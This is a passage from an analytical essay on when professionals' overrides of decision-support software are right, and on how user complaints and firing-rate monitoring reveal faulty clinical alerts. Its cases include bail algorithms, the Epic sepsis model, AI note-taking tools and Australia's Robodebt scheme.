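Patient outcomes are a better guide. In one of the reviewed studies, set in intensive care, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap is large, though hindsight may have widened it if the reviewers could see the injuries in the charts.

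Doctors are so often right when they override software meant to make prescribing safer mainly because serious dangers are rare. In the earlier example, the nurse is right 80 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent. If 200 of 10,000 patients are deteriorating, and both are as accurate with sick patients as with well ones, the nurse will dismiss 820 of the software's warnings and be correct in 784 cases, or 96 per cent. She will also raise 1,780 alarms that the software does not support, and only 16 of those patients will be deteriorating. Overall, she is right in 31 per cent of disagreements, as the formula predicts.

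So a high share of appropriate overrides may mean only that the software warns too readily, and does not show that doctors have better judgment than the software. The 4 per cent of dismissals that are wrong can also do most of the harm. In this example, they affect 36 patients who are deteriorating.

Override counts can also mislead. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure in a 2021–2022 trial. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 59.6 per cent of the time. Yet doctors who received the alert placed orders in line with its recommendation more often than doctors who did not receive it (49.9 per cent against 34.6 per cent), and their patients' blood pressure improved more. Many had apparently dismissed the alert, which popped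 up as soon as they opened the chart, and followed its advice later.

The doctors' comments show why they overrode the recommendations, and comments like these can also help to find faulty software. One doctor wrote that the patient had already suffered angioedema, a dangerous swelling, from the recommended class of drug. Others wrote that the patient's blood pressure was excellent at home, or that a specialist was managing it. Another had not yet met the patient, which is a complaint about timing rather than private information about the patient's condition.

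### Judges and hiring managers

The strongest evidence against overrides comes from bail courts, where judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

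Judging these overrides is difficult because a defendant in jail has little chance to misbehave, so nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a given shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their results indicate how the people whom stricter judges detained would probably have behaved. The researchers used this to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. Matching the release rates keeps a judge from looking worse merely for being lenient or strict.

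About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, though the standard error is 14 points. Of the defendants judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83 per cent of defendants, that implies a rate of roughly 9 per cent among the people they jailed, who were apparently safer on average than those they released.

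The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for similar-looking defendants, so their override rates would not have identified them. Experience, sex, race and political party did not predict who they were either, although former police officers were less likely to be among them. The difference seems to be how judges used information that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges put more weight than the weaker ones on mental health, drug use and money, and less on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence.

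Angelova and colleagues tested the objection that the judges were pursuing something other than low misconduct. They counted only violent offences, then weighted offences by their cost to society, and the results barely changed. The law also gave the judges a single aim, which is unusual. A social worker or teacher normally has several, and a score that predicts only one of those aims is a poor standard for judging how well they meet the others.

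The judges also had much less information than most frontline professionals. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A hotline worker in Allegheny County has spoken to the person reporting the family and can search hundreds of items in its records. The bail study is good evidence that discretion without much extra information does harm, but it is weaker evidence about a nurse who has spent the whole shift with a patient.

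Decision-makers also respond to the personal consequences they might face for an override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. She argues that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of certain decisions. A judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if it goes badly, as probably does a nurse who dismisses a warning.

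The evidence on hiring managers is also unflattering. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. An early version of the paper covers 131 locations that adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed in the job about 15 per cent longer. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often overruled the test ended up with worse hires.

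If managers had made exceptions mainly because they spotted something valuable in an interview, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires. The early version attributes the exceptions to bias instead. But this compares managers, so some individual exceptions may still have been excellent. Length of stay is also only one measure of a good worker. A manager who picks someone unusually capable may lose that person to a better job within months, and that would count as a bad hire in the data.

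Research is mixed on whether doctors have good reason to depart from guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. They cite another in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more.

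The bail and hiring results are compatible with those from Allegheny County, and the formula predicts both patterns. The bail algorithm was working as intended, so the judges were mostly overriding sound recommendations. In Allegheny, overrides succeeded most clearly when a fault had made the score less accurate than usual and the workers had other sources to consult.

### Overrides as systems improve

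If practitioners stay at 80 per cent accuracy while the software improves from 90 to 99 per cent, the share of disagreements in which they are right falls from 31 to 4 per cent. With the software at 99 per cent, overriding it at every disagreement would fix 8 errors in 1,000 cases and introduce 198. Better systems make the average override less valuable, and a professional who keeps overriding a very accurate one on general instinct will mostly do harm.

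However, average accuracy can hide local failures. Allegheny's tool gave reasonable scores to most families while a fault distorted the scores of others. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time overall might be right only 60 per cent of the time for one group of patients. For that group, the nurse who is right 80 per cent of the time would again be right in 73 per cent of disagreements. She cannot see the software's accuracy drop, so she has to infer it from the patient in front of her.

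These studies measured only overrides of scores, tests or alerts, most of them from before 2020. None involved a language model, so the percentages do not carry over directly. Each quantity in the arithmetic probably changes when a language model gives the advice.

With language models, practitioners have less information that the system lacks. The bail algorithm did not use written notes about a defendant's mental illness or housing, but a language model can read such notes, and software that listens to a consultation also receives much of what the patient says. Practitioners and models may also share more errors. If a doctor writes down the wrong drug history and the model bases its advice on that note, the two will agree on the mistake.

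Explanations could make workers better or worse at catching errors. The Allegheny tool showed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had also displayed its inputs, workers might have noticed the fault, or might have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records. The second possibility is more worrying with language models, which give fluent reasons by default. Professionals may also override too often. In the 2026 experiment with the US Military Academy described earlier, people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. If professionals treat an accurate model that way, most of their overrides will be mistakes.

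An override is also harder to define. A drafted care plan may contain thirty claims, and a doctor who corrects one and signs the plan has overridden the model once and accepted the other twenty-nine claims, possibly without reading them closely. A fair test would record the professional's answer before showing the model's, then compare both with the patient's outcome. This would measure how accurate each is and how often they make the same mistake. Override logs alone cannot measure this, because they omit the errors that the professional and the model share.

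Local knowledge should keep its value longest when it concerns facts the system cannot get, such as how a patient looks, an error in the record, or something that changed an hour ago. The dialysis catheter in the Nevada case was such a fact if nobody had entered it in the record. Local knowledge also helps when the system is answering a slightly different question from the one the practitioner faces, as with the child who was already in custody.

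Extra information is not enough, though, since the weaker bail judges also had it and used it badly. A practitioner who overrides an accurate system should be able to name a fact the system lacks and explain why it changes the answer. A vague feeling that the score is wrong doesn't meet that standard, but it can justify taking the patient's pulse again.

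## Complaints as evidence that a whole system is faulty

An objection that is too weak to settle one patient's treatment can still be useful evidence about the software. The nurse on the invented ward who dismissed the red banner may have been wrong about the man on the stairs. But suppose thirty nurses on six wards dismiss the same banner in a month, and each notes that the patient has just come back from physiotherapy. Even if a few of those patients really are deteriorating, the notes are evidence of a fault, because software that misreads exercise would produce this pattern, while the nurses' own mistakes would be unlikely to cluster around physiotherapy.

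The notes are weaker evidence if they have a common source. If a colleague had warned everyone that the banner misfires after physiotherapy, the nurses might only be repeating that opinion, and thirty notes would be little more evidence than one. The claim would still be worth checking, which the hospital could do by comparing its log of banners with its physiotherapy timetable.

### What clinicians typed into the override box

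Partners HealthCare, a group of hospitals in Boston, let clinicians type a reason when they dismissed an alert in its record system, and it had collected thousands of these comments. The alerts all followed fixed rules that people had written. The hospitals kept the comments for auditing, and nobody was using them to look for faults until a student researcher happened to notice that some of the writers sounded angry. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then tested whether the comments could be used to identify faulty alerts systematically.

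The researchers counted 282 rules that had produced at least one alert between May 2015 and March 2017. Of these, 120 had received ten or more comments each, for a total of 36,369. For each of the 120, a reviewer checked up to 50 randomly chosen comments against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. The reviewer classed a rule as broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to that logic, and as one that "could be improved" if it worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart. A second reviewer checked the findings, and the two discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

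Of the 120 rules reviewed, 62 were classed as broken and 13 as improvable, and no fault was found in the other 45. Aaron and colleagues report that the comments uncovered malfunctions in 26 per cent of all active rules, counting both the broken and the improvable ones (75 of 282). The broken rules alone make up 22 per cent. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But a single wrong alert was enough to class a rule as broken, so some of the 62 may have worked properly nearly all the time.

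The comments often helped explain the fault as well. One rule warned doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test, and doctors kept replying that the potassium was fine. The rule required a number, but the laboratory sometimes entered a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning the blood sample had spoiled. After the hospitals corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended beta blockers for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, and one doctor commented "you are stupid". The complaint was justified but did not identify the cause, which was that the drug database filed carvedilol under a different class.

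A third rule asked for blood tests in patients who were using the drug cyclosporine only as eye drops. Similar mistakes have happened outside Boston. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions at various organisations that involved the way a patient takes a drug.

Reading every comment takes time, so Aaron and colleagues also tested three automatic ways to decide which rules to examine first. The simplest ranked rules by the share of their alerts that drew a comment. Another ranked them by the share of their comments that matched a list of words, phrases and punctuation suggesting frustration. The last used a naive Bayes classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which words tend to appear in comments worth investigating. The researchers then counted how many rules near the top of each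 ranking were faulty, meaning broken or improvable.

| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 12 or 13 | 0.5 |
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with "cranky" words | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments the classifier picked out | 17 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Ranking by how often clinicians commented therefore did no better than random ordering, and at the top of the list it did noticeably worse. The other two methods worked fairly well, though the researchers compiled the list of cranky words from the same hospitals' comments, so that list may work less well elsewhere. Partners decided that the classifier was not worth the extra work. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so its staff could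 read them all. They now receive a daily email with the cranky comments highlighted.

### Comparing an alert with its own past

Complaint counts can still be useful even though the simplest ranking, by comment rate, fails. Some alerts constantly attract comments for harmless reasons. A doctor who dismisses a flu vaccine reminder may write "patient declined", which isn't a criticism of the reminder. Suppose doctors comment on that reminder 12 per cent of the times it appears, every month, while the comment rate for a drug alert jumps from its usual 1 per cent to 5 per cent after an update. Ranking by comment rate would put the flu reminder first, but comparing each alert with its own past would pick out the drug alert.

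The arithmetic is simple enough for a hospital to set a threshold in advance. Suppose an alert usually draws complaints on 2 per cent of its firings, so the hospital expects 4 complaints in every 200 firings. It decides to investigate whenever 200 firings bring 10 or more. If complaints are rare and independent of one another, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* complaints is:

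e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the expected number of complaints. With λ = 4, the probabilities for 0 to 9 complaints add up to 99.2 per cent, which leaves a 0.8 per cent chance of reaching 10 by luck. If a software change breaks the alert and complaints rise to 10 per cent of firings, the expected number becomes 20 and the chance of reaching 10 rises to 99.5 per cent.

| Complaint rate | Expected complaints in 200 firings | Chance of 10 or more |
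|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 4 | 0.8% |
| 4% | 8 | 28% |
| 6% | 12 | 76% |
| 10% | 20 | 99.5% |

About 4 of the 20 complaints after the change would have arrived anyway, and some of the 20 may be mistaken. This matters little, because the threshold already allows for the usual number of mistaken complaints. But as the table shows, the threshold would usually miss a fault that only doubled the complaint rate. A lower threshold would catch more of those faults but also raise more false alarms.

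Rare false alarms add up when a hospital has many alerts. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, counted 876 alerts at Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners). If each had a 0.8 per cent chance of crossing its threshold by luck, about 7 would do so in every round of checks. Suppose also that 1 alert in 100 has broken since the last round, and that complaints about it have risen to 10 per cent. An alert that crosses the threshold then has about a 55 per cent chance of being faulty, which is a good reason to examine it before deciding whether to switch it off.

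The 2 per cent in the example is realistic. Clinicians commented on 1.8 per cent of firings at Mass General Brigham and 0.9 per cent at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, although many of those comments were not complaints. The assumption of independence is weaker, because one exasperated doctor can write ten comments in a shift. A hospital would do better to count the people who complain than the comments.

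A rise can also have a cause outside the software and still be worth investigating. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined override trends at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023. Overrides of one alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions, rose sharply in April. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent changes to it. But the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, so the same alert was now interrupting people who worked under different rules.

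Comparing an alert's complaint rate with its past rate cannot reveal that the alert never worked. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, analysed 68 malfunctions at 14 American sites, 37 of which had been present since the day the alert went live. Such an alert may draw the same high rate of complaints every month, so somebody has to read the complaints to find the fault.

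### Who finds the faults

Users had reported 37 of those 68 malfunctions (a different 37 from those already mentioned). Analysts found 17 by studying how often alerts fired, 5 by reading override comments and 5 by testing. The remaining 4 were found in other ways, such as during a demonstration. The largest group of cases came from interviews in which staff recalled malfunctions, so the sample probably overrepresents faults that somebody had complained about. The researchers also left out most of the faults that hospitals had fixed in testing before launch.

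*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the executives responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, compared with 9 who had found them through ongoing tests. None was totally confident that existing checks would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

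All these figures describe faults that hospitals know about. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 25 staff at three Sydney hospitals, who also said that frontline clinicians detected most errors caused by the record system. However, the paper cites earlier research at two hospitals that found 493 such errors, of which staff had previously detected only 13 per cent, so clinicians can make most of the discoveries and still miss most errors.

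Users are often the quickest to detect a conspicuous fault. At one of the two organisations that Rubins and colleagues studied, a developer temporarily changed an alert about a class of antidepressants so that it would appear for every adult, to make it easier to screenshot for a training document. The temporary version then went live by accident. Within minutes of the clinics opening, clinicians were sending complaints through a feedback link in the alert, and the software team fixed the error within four hours of its release. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with about 1.5 a day now. The help desk also received reports of the error, but the team estimated that waiting for them would have delayed the fix by hours or even a day.

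A single comment can expose a faulty alert if it contains a fact that someone can check. Another alert warned anaesthetists that a patient had not received a beta blocker before heart surgery. One user replied that the patient had, and the team found that the alert's list of beta blockers left out carvedilol, the same drug that had caused trouble in the earlier Boston study. Adding carvedilol to the list cut the alert's firings by 97 per cent. By contrast, users who clicked a frowning face without explaining why gave the team nothing to investigate.

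Reading the comments takes staff at Mass General Brigham about an hour every working day, plus half an hour when they need to check charts. Much of what they read is irrelevant, and some clinicians typed their passwords into the comment box by mistake. In a sample of feedback from the two organisations, 19 per cent of comments were complaints that the alert was firing inappropriately, and 22 per cent were only clinical reasons for an exception.

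Language models can take over some of this reading. Clinicians at Vanderbilt wrote 85,886 comments in one year, an average of 239 per alert. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 3,919 comments about eight alerts and asked it to summarize the main reasons for overriding the alerts. Two doctors summarized the same comments. Five experts then rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The model scored 3.4 for completeness and the doctors 2.7, while both scored 4.5 for accuracy. The experts spotted no invented content.

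This test covered summarizing, and nobody measured whether the summaries helped anyone find more broken alerts. Summarizing can conflict with finding faults, because a good summary gives most space to the most common reasons, while the comment that exposes a fault may be the only one of its kind, like the one about carvedilol. Much stronger models are now available, and a hospital could ask one to check every comment against the patient's chart and the alert's logic, as Aaron and colleagues did by hand. A fair test would use alerts already known to be faulty or sound, and count how many faulty ones the model finds and how many sound ones it wrongly flags.

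### The Epic sepsis model

Complaints and statistics both played a part in the history of a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to hospitals. The model was trained on patient data and estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of American hospitals use it.

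During the first wave of COVID-19, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that Epic's sepsis model was producing too many alerts. The university paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. *Epic's sepsis model linked to potential alert fatigue after 43% increase*, in Becker's Hospital Review, attributes the pause to the nurses' reports. Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the university, described the nurses' complaint in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), saying that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable".

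Singh and others later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. According to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, the daily number of alerts was 43 per cent higher in the three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case than in the three weeks before, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. The increase fits the burden the nurses described.

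The count does not show that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which the researchers thought could explain why a larger share of patients set off alerts. The nurses' complaint was still a good reason to act, because ward staff have limited time to respond to alerts, even accurate ones.

A separate study by Michigan researchers, published in June 2021, found a more serious problem. It compared the model's scores with what happened to patients during 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67 per cent) despite sending alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*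 adds that a patient with an alert had only a 12 per cent chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay. Staff would have had to evaluate eight such patients to find one case.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 76 to 83 per cent for the model, but the researchers found 63 per cent. They did not credit the model for predictions that came after a clinician had intervened, since an alert is of little use once treatment has begun. They also defined sepsis using criteria from public health and insurance authorities, whereas Epic's definition was based on treatment and care.

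The nurses' reports and the study concerned different faults. Nurses saw too many alerts and got them paused more than a year before the study appeared. They could not have seen on their screens that the model was missing two thirds of sepsis cases. Finding that out required the later records of patients who had never set off an alert. A daily count of alerts could also have revealed the surge in spring 2020, perhaps sooner, but according to the published accounts, nurses prompted the pause.

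Whether the pause helped patients is uncertain, because none of these accounts compares sepsis outcomes with the alerts on and off. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a response to the validation study in which the model's defenders argued that in real use it would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Alerts on 18 per cent of stays come to about 6,900, so the hospital would have had to respond to roughly 38 flagged stays for each of those 183 patients. That workload could be reasonable on a quiet ward with quick checks, but it was harder to justify in April 2020.

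Epic overhauled the model in 2022, making the score depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics and advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. These changes addressed the validation study's criticisms much more directly than they addressed the nurses' complaint about volume. Michigan Medicine reports that the Epic model's performance varied between nine hospitals in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022, so each hospital still needs to check its own model, even if nurses elsewhere are content with theirs.

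### Faults that draw no complaints

Missed sepsis cases are silent failures, faults that give the user nothing to notice. Wright and colleagues (2016) describe two silent failures and two noisy ones at the same Boston hospital, which makes the difference in detection unusually clear.

Users quickly reported failures that set off spurious alerts. After a software upgrade, alerts of all kinds appeared for the wrong patients, and the hospital's system recommended mammograms and cervical smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. Many users reported the problem immediately. In another case, a drug database failed and an alert began recommending aspirin-like drugs for heart patients who already took them. Users again complained almost at once, but the hospital needed 19 days to find and repair the fault. The alert fired 94,343 times in that period, about 70,000 more than expected.

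The silent failures lasted for years. One alert reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009 someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 but did not update the alert. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered the alert, so the number of alerts fell only gradually as new patients replaced existing ones. A researcher discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. By then it had failed to appear an estimated 9,774 times.

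The other silent failure affected a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, as Massachusetts law requires. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition specified a value, so no child could meet them, and the reminder stopped. It stayed off for 850 days, during which it should have fired about 177,000 times. The reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working. Wright and colleagues found the gap only afterwards, by graphing how often each of the hospital's 201 alerts had fired.

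Neither the complaint threshold nor the list of cranky words could have found these faults. An alert that stopped working would look like an improvement, since complaints about it would fall to zero. Hospitals therefore need to monitor how often alerts fire as well as complaints. In one case in the 2018 collection by Wright and colleagues, a hospital's records system lost its connection to an outside service that advised on scans, and an alert that usually fired more than 1,000 times a day stopped for four days. Nobody complained, but an automatic monitor detected the drop.

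Complaints can also fail to reveal a fault that is spread thinly across many places. If the 200 firings in the worked example were divided equally among 20 small hospitals, each hospital would get about 1 complaint from its 10 firings after the software change, instead of the usual 0.2. No hospital would be likely to notice anything odd, and almost none would reach 10 complaints in so few firings. Someone who could see the complaints from all 20 hospitals would count about 20 instead of the usual 4. In practice, often only the vendor can see them all, and it has a commercial reason to keep bad news quiet. Hospitals could share their complaint counts, provided they described the same faults in the same way.

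People also complain less about tools they like, and software that drafts medical notes can be very welcome. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, an AI agent that listens to consultations and updates the patient's record. Several of the researchers work for its developer, Canvas Medical. Clinicians sent in 107 pieces of feedback over three months, eight of which were about statements the software had attributed to the wrong person. One clinician called a patient's history nearly perfect, except that it recorded her father's psychiatric problems as her own.

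After the developers rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and switched to a different speech recognition service, such complaints became much rarer. Between September and December, error reports fell from 79 to 30 per cent of all feedback, while praise rose from 14 to 45 per cent. These are shares of feedback, not error rates, so they could also change if frustrated users stopped writing in. On the team's benchmark of 823 cases, the median score stayed at about 84 per cent through several changes to the instructions and data format, then jumped to about 95 per cent when the developers adopted newer language models. The complaints identified specific errors, but better models apparently accounted for most of the measured improvement in the notes.

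The clinician caught the mistake about the father's illness because they remembered the conversation and read the note closely. If they had signed it unread, a later doctor would have seen a plausible psychiatric history and had no reason to suspect an error. As notes get better, people have less reason to check them, and finding each remaining mistake depends more on luck.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an AI tool used in the medical records of 16 clinics in Kenya in 2024. Doctors reviewed 1,469 patient encounters and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. In 67 cases, the harmful recommendation ended up in the final record. In 118 encounters, the tool fully removed risks present in the clinicians' original notes, so it may well have done more good than harm. But a clinic that relied on complaints would probably have heard little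 about the 67 harmful recommendations, because the clinicians had let them stand.

Software that claims to detect AI-written essays may help the teachers who use it while its errors harm their pupils. Such detectors have a poor record, and OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. A teacher who suspects cheating may still welcome a program that seems to supply proof. Suppose pupils submit 2,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, and the detector flags 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 160 essays correctly and 36 wrongly, so nearly one accusation in five will be false.

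The teachers are badly placed to notice the detector's mistakes. Guilty and innocent pupils both tend to deny cheating, and teachers get no sign that the detector has missed 40 AI-written essays. If the 36 false flags are spread across a dozen classes, each teacher sees about three. The innocent pupils know that the detector is wrong, but their complaints are the least likely to be believed. A school could get better evidence by running the detector on essays that pupils had written under supervision, where every flag would be a known mistake.

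## Why correct warnings go unspoken or unheeded

A complaint can expose a faulty system only if someone makes it and someone with authority acts on it. On the invented ward, a nurse who knows that the red banner misfires after physiotherapy may still follow the protocol every time, because taking the observations is quicker than arguing and nobody will criticise her for it. If she does, the people who run the software don't hear about the problem from her. Another nurse may write to the committee that sets the threshold, be thanked, and still see the banner misfire a year later.

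A fault goes uncorrected whether a nurse never reports it or reports it and nobody acts, and the two cases need different remedies. A simpler reporting form might get the first nurse to speak up, but it would not help the second, whose report was received.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented case of warnings that were received but had no effect. The government used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, later heard 115 witnesses and obtained the internal emails. Robodebt used an automated rule, not machine learning, so experienced staff could work out exactly why it went wrong, which is harder with a model that learns its own patterns.

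The commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes the method. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, compared the income people declared with the pay their employers reported to the tax office. If the two differed, it wrote to ask the person for an explanation online. If the person did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. By law, however, benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

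Suppose a student earns 1,300 dollars a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other sixteen, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports 13,000 dollars for the year, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights at 500 dollars each. Under a simplified version of such rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight, so the system calculates that the department overpaid the student by 200 dollars in each of the sixteen fortnights. The student owes nothing but gets a bill for 3,200 dollars, and the scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty.

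Before Robodebt, compliance officers treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer before deciding whether there was a debt. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had put through the online process.

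Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, objected well before the national launch. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that Taylor first emailed her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. Taylor wrote that the department was asking staff to ignore evidence that no debt existed, which she called "a fraudulent act". According to Coade (2024), in *Colleen Taylor*, the help desk replied that people had an opportunity to explain why a debt was wrong, and that if they didn't take it, the department would rely on the matched data. That answer might have been fair if everyone had received the letters, but Taylor told her director and assistant director that many were going to old addresses.

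She also saw a fault unrelated to averaging. Tax records often list an employer under the name of a company or family trust, while the worker declares the name on the shopfront. An officer reading the file would realise that both names referred to the same job, but the computer treated the name in the tax records as a second, undeclared employer and counted the pay twice.

In January 2017, after weeks of press reports about false debts, the department's most senior official, Kathryn Campbell, told staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied in February that Campbell was being misled. Colleagues had urged Taylor to shorten the email, but she expected to get only one chance. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials then met her and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt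 Scheme's *Day 21 − Hearing Block 2, 15 December 2022* (2022) lists several drafts of a reply to her among the exhibits. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change. The department warned her by letter that she could face two years in prison for disclosing confidential information, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

Taylor seems to have followed every reporting procedure. She was specific, explained the cause, and went up the hierarchy one level at a time. She later told Coade that she had mistakenly assumed the people in charge didn't understand the problem and would put the scheme on hold once she explained it.

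Many of those warned about Robodebt's income averaging had already heard the objection. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy official had called the proposal flawed for the same reason. Pilots in 2015 showed that only about 40 per cent of people made contact after receiving a letter. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the commission's conclusion that, at full scale, 60 per cent of reviews could therefore be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

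The government had budgeted for savings of 1.7 billion dollars over five years, mostly from this measure, and managers judged their success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. There would be no real savings if the debts were false, so a manager who accepted Taylor's argument would have had to tell a minister that the budgeted savings did not exist.

The department did not mention staff concerns in its briefings to its minister during 2016, according to the same extracts. In January 2017, one worker took the concerns to a journalist instead. The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a response within 15 minutes of hearing about it, but did not address the claim that debts were wrong. According to a summary of the allegations, the worker described five kinds of error and said that officers could not check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. The department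 publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect but introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid. The check was a partial correction at best, because averaging continued.

Other staff describe open intimidation. Jeannie-Marie Blake, who worked on an early pilot, wrote in The Guardian that managers told her and others who raised concerns to resign, transfer or comply. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, in Lawyers Weekly, describes a court claim in which she alleges that her team leader gave her much the same choice in mid-2016. Tenille Collins, a director in the department, testified that a deputy secretary had repeatedly threatened her job, according to The Canberra Times. The deputy secretary has since died and cannot respond. Johnson (2023) reported that even in 2023,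 staff sent the commission anonymous submissions because they feared repercussions.

People have reason to emphasise their early doubts about a scheme that ended in disgrace, so recollections like these deserve some caution. Taylor's evidence is stronger because she wrote her emails at the time.

The outside checks failed as well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017. The departments misled his office, and he reported that the debts it raised were accurate given the available information. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove what someone had earned. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made it easier for the department to correct those cases and keep averaging everyone else's income.

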